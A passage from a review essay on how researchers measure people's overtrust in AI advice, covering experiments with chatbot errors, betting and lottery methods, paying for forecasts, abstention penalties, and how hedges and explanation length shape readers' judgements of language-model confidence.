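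People who choose to consult an AI may also be those most inclined to follow its advice. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In the first study, 200 participants could choose whether to see AI advice, and those who asked for it had more confidence in AI and less in themselves. The second study removed this self-selection by randomly assigning 300 participants to receive advice or not. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned access to the chatbot but not its use, so their accuracy figures are a fair comparison between groups, while the 92.7% and 79.8% cover only the occasions when participants chose to use it.

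The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Without AI, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They were also more accurate without AI, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%. Wrong AI answers reduced accuracy to 45.5% in the group with bonuses and feedback and 30.7% in the control group, a loss of just over a quarter in both. Participants may therefore have rejected more wrong answers mainly because more of them had worked out the right one, rather than because they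 had become better at judging when to trust the chatbot. The comparison is imprecise because each participant answered only one question without the chatbot.

Across all the experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of the cases where people consulted a faulty answer as surrender. But they infer surrender from the final answer and don't observe how much scrutiny came before it. A person would count as having surrendered even if they had worked through the puzzle, arrived at 10 cents and opened the chat only to confirm it. The experiments show convincingly that wrong answers from a chatbot lower people's accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

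### Why questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than testing their behaviour, and their responses are somewhat informative. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had consulted. But reported trust can change without a change in behaviour.

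PaperTrail is a program that splits a language model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims. It shows which claims the papers support and which relevant findings the answer leaves out. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested it with 26 NASA researchers. Each researcher edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with a standard display of source passages. Their average trust in the language model, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.22 with the standard display and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015).

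The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft participants left unedited:

reliance = 1 − (word changes between draft and final text) / (number of words in the longer text)

The score ignores very common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.73 with the standard display and 0.75 with PaperTrail, not a significant difference. People's questionnaire answers indicated more caution with PaperTrail, but they edited the drafts no more than with the standard display.

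Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the new interface may have taken time away from editing. Participants may also have trusted the whole system more because it was open about the model's faults, while trusting the model itself less. Or the display may have made some people more trusting and others less, and the effects cancelled out. The study is too small to rule out a modest change in reliance. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because slow responses kept them from engaging with the system.

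Someone who checks every claim in a draft and finds them all correct gets the same reliance score as someone who never reads it, because neither changes anything. Lower trust could therefore have led to more checking without more edits.

Even an honest and stable questionnaire answer can't show overtrust, because nobody can say what accuracy would justify a trust score of 4.22 out of 7.

### Written work and interaction logs

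Measuring whether people follow or reject advice works poorly when the AI produces a page of text instead of a yes or a no. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 people to write customer-support answers with AI suggestions, some of which contained invented information. Participants often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted, so they had neither followed nor rejected the AI's suggestion.

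Colombatto and colleagues removed one important step from each AI plan, then measured reliance by how closely participants' plans resembled the AI's text. Participants who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss such steps. These omissions revealed a failure to check the advice, which the similarity score couldn't show.

Another approach is to record what people do while they work on an answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, argue that researchers can't distinguish reasonable reliance from blind compliance by looking only at final results. In their study, 77 participants used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The chatbot's answers contained planted misinformation. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying,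 pasting and pauses of three seconds or more. The researchers then grouped similar stretches of activity and compared these groups with how much of the misinformation reached participants' final answers.

The study found five patterns of behavior linked to overreliance. Participants who let less misinformation through tended to read the task carefully at the start, move around the page in small steps and edit text after pasting it. Those who let more through often skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the misinformation anyway.

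If such patterns hold up elsewhere, software could warn a user before a mistake reaches the final document. But Liu and colleagues chose the patterns by how well they matched the final results, so researchers can't yet use the logs to make the distinction that the final results miss. The participants were also told to use the chatbot, and their time limits made it hard to finish without it, which would encourage anyone to copy. Copying is also sensible when the text is correct. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which the share of AI suggestions that programmers accepted was the best predictor of how productive they felt.

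### Planted errors and missing stakes

Researchers plant errors because natural ones may be too rare to study. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong on about half of the questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions designed so that the AI was almost always wrong, and notes that the effect is untested for AI that is usually right.

Following advice that is usually right can look like poor judgment under these conditions. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone does well to follow a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, but doing the same in an experiment where half the answers are wrong lowers their accuracy to 50%. Frequent errors could also make people more suspicious than usual, in which case the experiment would underestimate how often they follow wrong advice when errors are rare.

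The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment improved participants' accuracy overall, even though half its answers were wrong. Participants with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% without it. If they had behaved the same way, the chatbot would have had to be wrong about 64% of the time before access to it lowered their accuracy. They still missed many questions they would have got right if they had been better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, but most of them would have done worse by never using it.

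The other difficulty is that participants often lose little or nothing by answering wrongly. Shaw and Nave describe no payment for right answers in their first two experiments, and the NASA researchers were unpaid volunteers. When a mistake has no consequences, a rational user skips any check that takes effort. In the third experiment, a participant who thought the chatbot was 80% likely to be right could expect to gain about 4 cents from a perfect check, plus a slightly better chance in the lottery. These small rewards, together with feedback, raised accuracy without AI by 22 points, so the other participants were probably not trying as hard as they could. Their willingness to follow the chatbot may be a poor guide to what they would do with their own tax return.

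Even with higher stakes, following an AI's answer would show at most that a person preferred it to their own. They might think it 55% or 95% likely to be right, and having them bet on it can help distinguish the two.

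## Measuring overtrust with bets and wagers

If researchers only ask people how likely an AI system's answer is to be right, people lose nothing by giving a careless or insincere percentage. They may say 90% because the system has just stated 90%, or because they want to seem comfortable with technology.

A bet makes it costly to misstate one's confidence. Suppose someone says an answer is 90% likely to be right, but prefers a 75% chance of winning $10 to a bet that pays $10 if the answer is right. Their choice suggests that they don't believe the 90%. How much a bet reveals about someone's confidence depends on its rules, and some bets reveal much less than they seem to.

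### Choosing a stake

The most obvious design lets people choose how much money to stake on an answer. At even odds, they win the stake if the answer is right and lose it if the answer is wrong. If they think the answer has a chance p of being right, they expect to gain

p × stake − (1 − p) × stake = (2p − 1) × stake

Each dollar staked gains 2 cents on average if p is 51% and 90 cents if p is 95%, so a larger stake means a larger expected gain in both cases. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, therefore stakes the maximum whenever p is above 50% and nothing when it is below. The stake shows whether their belief is above or below 50%, but not whether it is 51% or 95%.

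Real people often stake an amount between zero and the limit. Risk aversion could explain this if the sums were large, but not if they are a few cents. In one standard model, a risk-averse bettor who believes they have a probability p of winning at even odds stakes a share 2p − 1 of their wealth. With $20 in total and a belief of 51%, they would want to stake 40 cents, so with a limit of 10 cents they would stake the full 10. Someone who stakes 5 cents is probably using the stake to rate their confidence.

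Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used small bets to track trust over 60 rounds. In each round, participants saw a question, an AI system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet 0 to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the result. The researchers simulated the AI system to control its errors. They also invented the facts behind the questions, because participants in an earlier version had looked up answers to real trivia questions.

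In ordinary rounds, the system was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. A control group had 60 ordinary rounds. The other participants had ten ordinary rounds, then five misleading ones, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The misleading answers were wrong with 70–100% confidence for one group and right with only 10–40% confidence for another.

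The group that saw confidently wrong answers staked 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. A within-person analysis estimated the drop in stakes at 1.4 cents. Right answers with low confidence reduced stakes by less, but reduced earnings by almost as much. After the misleading rounds, participants gained 5.2 cents a round in the control group, 4.2 cents in the group that saw right answers with low confidence, and 4.0 cents in the group that saw confidently wrong answers.

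Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no clear effect. Three lowered stakes by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, while seven or nine lowered them no further than five did. Recovery was slow and incomplete. In the group with five, participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, judging 86% correctly up to round 40 and 90% after it, but their average stake stayed at about 5.3 cents. When the system was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, stakes fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

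A high stake in this game can reflect trust in the confidence score rather than in the answer. For example, someone who sees 25% confidence may judge the answer wrong and stake 10 cents on that judgment. The drop in stakes therefore mostly measures lost trust in the score.

Some of that loss was reasonable. By the end of the misleading rounds, a typical participant in the confidently wrong group had seen about eight answers with at least 70% confidence, five of them wrong, and could not have known that the errors were over.

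The control group bet more cautiously than it needed to. In ordinary rounds, every answer with more than 55% confidence was right and every answer with less than 45% was wrong, so the confidence score was much more reliable than its percentages implied. In one version of the experiment, control participants judged 92% of answers correctly. They earned 5.3 cents a round, but at that accuracy they would have earned 8.4 cents by staking the full 10 cents each time.

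### Choosing between the AI system and a lottery

People's bets can reveal their beliefs more exactly if they compare each bet with a lottery that has known odds. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if the AI system's answer is right, and another pays $10 with a stated probability. Someone who prefers the AI ticket to a 60% lottery but prefers a 90% lottery to the AI ticket probably thinks the answer has between a 60% and a 90% chance of being right. Their matching probability is the lottery chance at which they find the two tickets equally attractive. Both tickets pay either $10 or nothing, so even a person who dislikes risk should take the one they think is more likely to win.

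Researchers can find the matching probability in one step with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The participant names a number q, and a computer draws a lottery chance x at random from 0 to 1. The participant gets the AI ticket if x is no higher than q, and otherwise gets a lottery ticket that wins with chance x. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses this rule to measure people's confidence in their own estimates, with a bet that pays if the estimate is within three percentage points of the truth. The same rule works for an AI system's answer.

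The rule rewards honesty. If the participant believes that the answer has a chance b of being right, naming q gives them an overall chance of winning of

q × b + (1 − q²)/2

The first term covers the draws that give them the AI ticket, and the second covers the lotteries they get instead. The sum is highest when q equals b. If they name a higher number, they give up some lotteries that are better than the AI ticket, and if they name a lower one, they accept some that are worse.

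Suppose an AI system states 90% confidence in an answer, answers of this kind are right 70% of the time, and the user's matching probability is 85%. The user overtrusts the answer by 85 − 70 = 15 points. But a researcher who compared the user's belief only with the stated 90% would think the user sceptical, because it is 5 points lower.

This overtrust costs the user very little. Their choice is a mistake only if the computer draws a lottery chance between 70% and 85%, which happens 15% of the time. In those cases they keep a ticket with a 70% chance of winning instead of a lottery with an average chance of 77.5%. With a $10 prize, they lose 75 cents on average when this happens, so the overall expected loss is

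(0.85 − 0.70)² / 2 × $10 ≈ $0.11

The user can expect to win $7.34, compared with $7.45 for someone who names 70%. A user who names 100% wins only 45 cents less, on average, than one who names 70%. People do best under this rule by answering honestly, but they have little reason to spend even a minute working out how accurate the system is.

### When people like or dislike unknown odds

People know the lottery's odds but not the odds that the AI system is right. Economists call unknown odds ambiguity, and people's attitudes to it can make a matching probability differ from their belief. Someone who thinks an answer is 85% likely to be right may still choose an 80% lottery over a bet on the answer because they prefer known odds.

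A second bet helps to correct for this. Suppose a person has a matching probability of 80% for a bet that the answer is right and 10% for a bet that it is wrong. These add up to 90%, when they should add up to 100%. Splitting the missing 10 points equally gives an estimated belief of 85% that the answer is right.

This correction doesn't work for people who treat all unknown chances as closer to fifty-fifty than they believe them to be. Economists call this ambiguity-generated insensitivity. An insensitive person might have a matching probability of 65% for something they think is 80% likely and 35% for something they think is 20% likely. The two add up to 100%, so the second bet doesn't expose the insensitivity. To detect it, researchers can divide the possible outcomes into three or more groups. If someone has a matching probability of 40% for each of two groups but only 60% for a bet that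 covers both, they are not distinguishing enough between less likely and more likely events.

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* describes a laboratory experiment that measured both attitudes. Participants could earn money by deciding how far to trust financial forecasts from human analysts or machine-learning systems. On average they liked ambiguity, which would push matching probabilities above people's beliefs. If the user in the earlier example also liked ambiguity, their 85% might reflect a belief of only 80%, and 5 of the 15 points of apparent overtrust would come from that preference.

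Participants had similar attitudes to ambiguity for both kinds of analyst, so these attitudes can't explain a preference for one over the other. But participants were more optimistic about the accuracy of the machine-learning forecasts, and this optimism predicted greater trust in them. The more insensitive participants were, the less their trust reflected their beliefs, and insensitivity was higher among those with more financial knowledge. Telling users how accurate a system is could therefore correct their beliefs without much effect on what they do, even when they are well informed.

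### Counting on the next prediction

In a simpler bet, people decide only whether the next prediction will be right. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) used this kind of bet in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*. They recruited 900 people and analysed the results of 810, leaving out the fastest and slowest. Each participant saw 24 track records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided whether to "count on" the ninth being a success. The computer then picked one of the 24 decisions, which paid £0.75 if it was correct.

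Everyone saw the same records, but the researchers attributed them to different sources. Some participants were told that ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot had predicted whether share prices would rise or fall, and others that a person had. For the rest, a success meant that a die had landed above a fixed but unknown threshold.

A correct "yes" and a correct "no" paid the same, so neither answer was safer and risk aversion shouldn't matter. But each decision shows only whether the participant put the chance of success above or below 50%. Herold and colleagues therefore compared decisions for each record with decisions for its mirror image, in which every success became a failure.

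When a record was mostly successes instead of mostly failures, the share of participants who counted on another success rose by 56 percentage points for AI, 61 for people and 30 for dice. The difference between AI and people was not significant when the researchers compared participants' averages, but it was in a regression on individual decisions. The difference between AI and dice was clear in both. Participants also expected luck with dice to turn, and were about 14 points less likely to count on success when a dice record's successes came late instead of early. The order made almost no difference for AI or people.

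The experiment doesn't directly measure overtrust, because it doesn't compare participants' beliefs with the AI models' accuracy. But the dice results suggest that people read too much into the forecasters' records, or too little into the dice. A dice record is useful evidence about the hidden threshold. If all six thresholds are equally likely, then after six successes in eight rolls, the next roll has about a 70% chance of success. A few correct guesses about share prices are probably much weaker evidence of skill, yet participants reacted to them almost twice as strongly as to the dice records.

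Participants then learned how many of their decisions had been correct and chose between AI and human predictions for one final bet. The researchers could vary this feedback without lying because, in their data, the same eight outcomes had sometimes preceded a success and sometimes a failure. Among people who had seen AI records, 65% chose AI again after good results and 47% after bad ones. Among those who had seen human records, 25% chose human predictions again after good results and 12% after bad ones. The effect of feedback did not differ significantly between the two groups.

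Many people switched from human predictions to AI, apparently because they preferred it and not just because they were curious about a new source. About 80% of the dice group also chose AI, although both options were new to them.

### Paying for a forecast

Another way to measure belief is to ask how much people will pay to see a forecast. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, did this with 311 students at the University of Osaka. The students saw ten charts, each showing a year of share prices, and predicted the price 30 days later. Each prediction earned 20 points, minus one point for each percentage point of error. Before predicting the same prices again, the students stated the most they would pay, from 0 to 10 points, to see another forecast for each chart.

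The computer drew a random price for each chart. If the price was no higher than the student's limit, the student paid it and saw the forecast. As with the lottery, students did best to set the limit at what they thought the forecast was worth, because with a higher limit they might pay more than that. One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, another the average forecasts of 198 certified financial analysts, and a third the average forecasts of 233 students.

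| Source | Average limit offered | Gain in accuracy when bought | Gain after paying for it | Highest limit that would have broken even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0.07 | −3.08 | 0 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 0.94 | −2.17 | 1.94 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.21 | −1.43 | 1.11 |

All figures are in points, and one point is worth one percentage point of error. A student who offered 4.97 points therefore acted as if the algorithm would reduce their error by about five percentage points. Those who bought its forecasts improved by only 0.07 points, while students in the same group improved by 0.5 points without buying.

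At this stage the students knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, so the overpayment doesn't show that they reasoned badly from what they knew. Their offers may also have reflected more than their beliefs about accuracy. The researchers had given them 10 points per question to spend, and people tend to spend money more freely when they haven't earned it. Some may also have been curious to see the forecasts.

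The second experiment, with 201 participants, dealt with both problems. Participants earned their spending money by doing a tedious task with on-screen sliders. After each of 20 rounds, they saw the forecast whether or not they had bought it, along with its error and the effect on their earnings, so nobody had to pay to satisfy their curiosity. With the same descriptions of the sources as in the first experiment, first-round offers averaged 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts. The lower offers suggest that curiosity and free money had inflated offers in the first experiment, although the design had changed in other ways too. Shorter descriptions, which left out details such as how the algorithm had learned from past prices, did not significantly change the offers.

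Even with full feedback, participants kept overpaying, especially for the algorithm. Their offers fell by only about one point over the 20 rounds. Hanaki and colleagues found that people focused mainly on whether a forecast had improved their accuracy, and less on whether the improvement was worth the price.

How much people were willing to pay for advice also poorly predicted how much they used it. In the first experiment, students moved about 80% of the way towards a forecast from the algorithm or the analysts, regardless of how much they had been willing to pay. In the second, participants offered similar amounts for both sources but moved further towards the analysts' forecasts (71–77% of the way) than the algorithm's (59–62%).

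### Penalties and the option to abstain

People who can say "I don't know" also reveal something about their beliefs when they choose to answer. If a right answer earns a gain, a wrong answer brings a penalty and abstaining pays nothing, answering is worthwhile on average when

p × gain > (1 − p) × penalty

which means that p must be greater than penalty / (gain + penalty). If the gain and the penalty are equal, a risk-neutral person should answer only when they are more than 50% confident. A penalty three times the gain raises this break-even point to 75%. With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough, so abstaining has no financial advantage.

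In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro describe five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could abstain from any of them. Some had access to advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen the questions to mislead it. Participants decided whether to see the advice in the first four experiments (1a to 3), while in the last it appeared automatically. When money was at stake, each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents.

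| Experiment | Money at stake | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

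Access to AI advice almost eliminated abstention and also reduced the number of right answers. Some participants must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would have answered correctly on their own.

Answering every question was no mistake when there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the results with penalties are more revealing. In the third experiment, participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 6 cents per question. They would have done better to abstain from every question. Participants had to get 50% of the questions they answered right to break even. Those without AI came close, with 46% right, while those with AI got only 17% right.

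The second experiment also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, which helps to show whether they were overconfident or too willing to take risks. With money at stake, average confidence was 73.5% with AI and 37.7% without it. Someone who is 73.5% confident should answer, so the participants with AI went wrong mainly by being overconfident. Participants without AI seem to have been slightly too willing to answer. Even if they had zero confidence on every question they skipped, their average confidence on the questions they answered would be 48%, just under the break-even point.

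However, people abstained much less often without AI in this experiment than in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the confidence question may have encouraged guessing, and they dropped it from the later experiments.

Money made people more careful with the AI. When advice was optional, they asked for it on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in the second experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the third. Participants with AI also gave more right answers in all three experiments that used money, including the one where they couldn't avoid the advice. The researchers predicted that penalties would increase abstention less among people with AI than among those without it, but they found no significant difference in any of these experiments.

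Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in abstention can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way to know that. Several leading models often answered five of the six questions correctly, so it wasn't absurd to expect good advice. In the experiments, people believed the AI far more than its accuracy warranted, and this cost them money.

### Other motives behind a bet

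People's bets depend on their tastes as well as their beliefs. The designs differ in how well they separate the two.

| Design | Risk aversion | Dislike of unknown odds | Enjoyment of gambling | Size of the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a stake | Lowers the stake | Lowers the stake | Raises the stake | Up to 10 cents a round |
| AI system or lottery | Cancels out | Lowers the matching probability, but a second bet can help correct it | Mostly cancels out, since both options are gambles | About 11 cents for 15 points of overtrust with a $10 prize |
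| Counting on the next prediction | Cancels out | Mostly cancels out, since both answers have unknown odds | Mostly cancels out, since everyone has to bet | £0.75 for one of 24 decisions |
| Paying for a forecast | Could raise or lower the price | Lowers the price | May raise the price, as curiosity does | About 2 yen a question for offering 5 points for a worthless forecast |
| Penalty with an option to abstain | Increases abstention | Increases abstention | Reduces abstention | 10 cents a question |

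Participants with AI answered nearly every question. Risk aversion and a dislike of unknown odds can't explain this, because both should have made them abstain more. Enjoyment of guessing is also an unlikely explanation, because participants without AI presumably enjoyed guessing too, and they abstained far more often.

Bets on AI and bets on people are harder to compare, because people may have feelings about the source itself. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* reports an experiment in which participants risked money by trusting either a person or a machine. They trusted people less, even after the researchers accounted for their beliefs and their attitudes to ambiguity. One explanation is that being let down by a person hurts more. A higher bet on a machine may therefore reflect fear of betrayal by people rather than a belief that the machine is more reliable. People may also dislike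 choosing algorithms. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates this dislike from doubts about an algorithm's ability, though participants who evaluated answers to economic questions showed no systematic preference for human ones.

Experiments with real money have also produced conflicting results on whether people trust AI too much or too little. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans and found that investors changed their expectations less in response to an analyst's forecast when the analyst used AI, because they found the forecast less credible. Elder, Canfield and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Pass*, note that people tend to underuse AI recommendations when outcomes are uncertain. The students Hanaki and colleagues tested may have been unusually keen on algorithms, or the task may explain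 the difference.

Small stakes are the hardest problem to avoid. Hanaki and colleagues made each point worth ten times as much in their second experiment, but they paid for only one forecast, so a point was worth 1.5 yen on average in both experiments. In the lottery example, 15 points of overtrust would cost only $1.13 even with a $100 prize. However, 10 cents a question made Marcoccia and colleagues' participants consult the AI less often. It is still unknown whether larger sums would bring people's beliefs closer to the AI's real accuracy.

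Even with large stakes, a bet measures only how likely a person thinks an answer is to be right. To learn how confident the person thought the system sounded, researchers have to ask directly.

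## How people judge confidence from wording and manner

Most chatbot answers don't give confidence as a percentage, so readers have to judge how sure the system is from other cues, such as hedges like "I think", the length of the answer, the reasons it gives and how fast it appears. Readers may also already have a view of how good AI systems are at the task. Colombatto and colleagues point out that people ask for more advice when they believe in an adviser's expertise or when the adviser seems confident, but that it is still unclear how much such judgements contribute to reliance on generative AI.

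Most experiments on chatbot answers ask readers how likely an answer is to be right, or record what they do with it. So they measure trust or reliance, and give only indirect evidence of how confident readers think the chatbot is.

### The calibration gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' estimates of the probability that each answer was right. In their study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, each of 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations. The three models, which are now old, were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini (called GPT-4o in the paper).

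Participants never saw the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated it from the token probabilities of the options. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models wrote without being told how sure to sound. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) and the model's.

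| Model | Questions | ECE, model | ECE, readers | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers thought the answers were more accurate than they were. For GPT-4o mini it was only 2 points. But for all three models, readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.6). The models' probabilities held useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers.

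The choice of questions could explain some of the overestimation. The researchers selected questions for an even spread of internal confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but on 85% of the 5,000 they were drawn from. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have guessed too high without misreading anything. This can't explain the overestimation for PaLM 2, which was right on 50% of the selected questions and 51% of the full set.

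Readers seem to have had little knowledge of their own to draw on. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might write a convincing explanation for an answer with low internal confidence. Training on people's preferences may favour detailed explanations. Or, once the model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

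### Hedges

The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording. The researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and showed different readers the same answer with different wording. Trust fell at each step from "sure" to "not sure" for all three models.

The hedged explanations often included reasons for doubt, so readers could judge confidence from content as well as tone. For example, one of GPT-3.5's explanations for a physics question contained doubts about option A and then gave option D as the correct answer.

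Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, changed only the opening words of AI responses. They asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw responses from a fictional search engine, adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of its answers were wrong. For one group, half of the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The computer chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was right.

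| Group | Agreed with the AI | Right answers | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

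A comparison of answers within each group even suggests the opposite, that impersonal hedges reduce agreement more than first-person hedges do. Participants who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones, a significant difference. With first-person hedges, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant.

One possible explanation is that first-person hedges made people doubt the whole system, while impersonal hedges made them doubt only the hedged answer. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group blamed its limitations, compared with 7.4%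 of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. This explanation is tentative because the accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis with only a few questions per person.

The hedges improved accuracy because the system was unreliable and participants could find better information elsewhere. Participants without AI were the most accurate, and 92.9% of their answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19.1% in the group whose AI never hedged. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers. The results showed some sign of this problem. When the system was right, participants in the impersonal group answered 94.8% of the questions correctly if the response had no hedge and 83.1% if it had one.

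### Length and explanations

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations in their second experiment. Long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Readers trusted the long explanations most and the version without an explanation least.

Longer explanations did not help readers spot errors. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, both close to the chance level of 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of accuracy.

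Judging an answer by the number of reasons given for it may work tolerably well with people, because someone who can give several reasons often knows more about the subject than someone who can't give any. But a language model can produce a paragraph of reasons for almost any answer, so the number of reasons is much weaker evidence.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. However, people relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A reader can notice an inconsistency without knowing the subject, but only by following the explanation, so at least some participants must have followed the explanations and not just noticed that they were there.

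### Matching wording to internal confidence

If hedges change what readers believe, a system could hedge only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this by filtering ratings from their second experiment, rather than by showing people explanations matched to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" ratings when internal confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ratings between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ratings above 75%.

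With matched wording, readers' ECE for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.264 to 0.150, and their AUROC rose from 0.589 to 0.694. Readers also improved with the other two models. For GPT-4o mini, readers were better calibrated than the model, with an ECE of 0.111 compared with 0.141.

These figures look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the ECE for GPT-3.5 was 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649, both still clearly better than with the default explanations. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching the wording to the model's confidence helped about as much.

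The simulation does not account for people learning how reliable a system's hedges are. Its readers saw hedges on right and wrong answers alike, so they had no reason to give the hedges more weight than their wording implied. People who spent weeks using a system whose hedges matched its accuracy might come to rely on them more.

Matching did not help readers answer more questions correctly. They could better tell which answers were doubtful, but they didn't know enough to replace them. The bookkeeper is in a better position because she can have a hedged answer checked for $15 without knowing any tax law herself.

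### The same phrase in different settings

In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a phrase has the same effect wherever it appears. Participants played a game in which they saw a question and the beginning of an AI system's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…", but not the answer. They could use the hidden answer or say they would look it up later. They gained points for using a right answer, lost points for using a wrong one, and scored zero for choosing to look it up. The points did not affect their pay.

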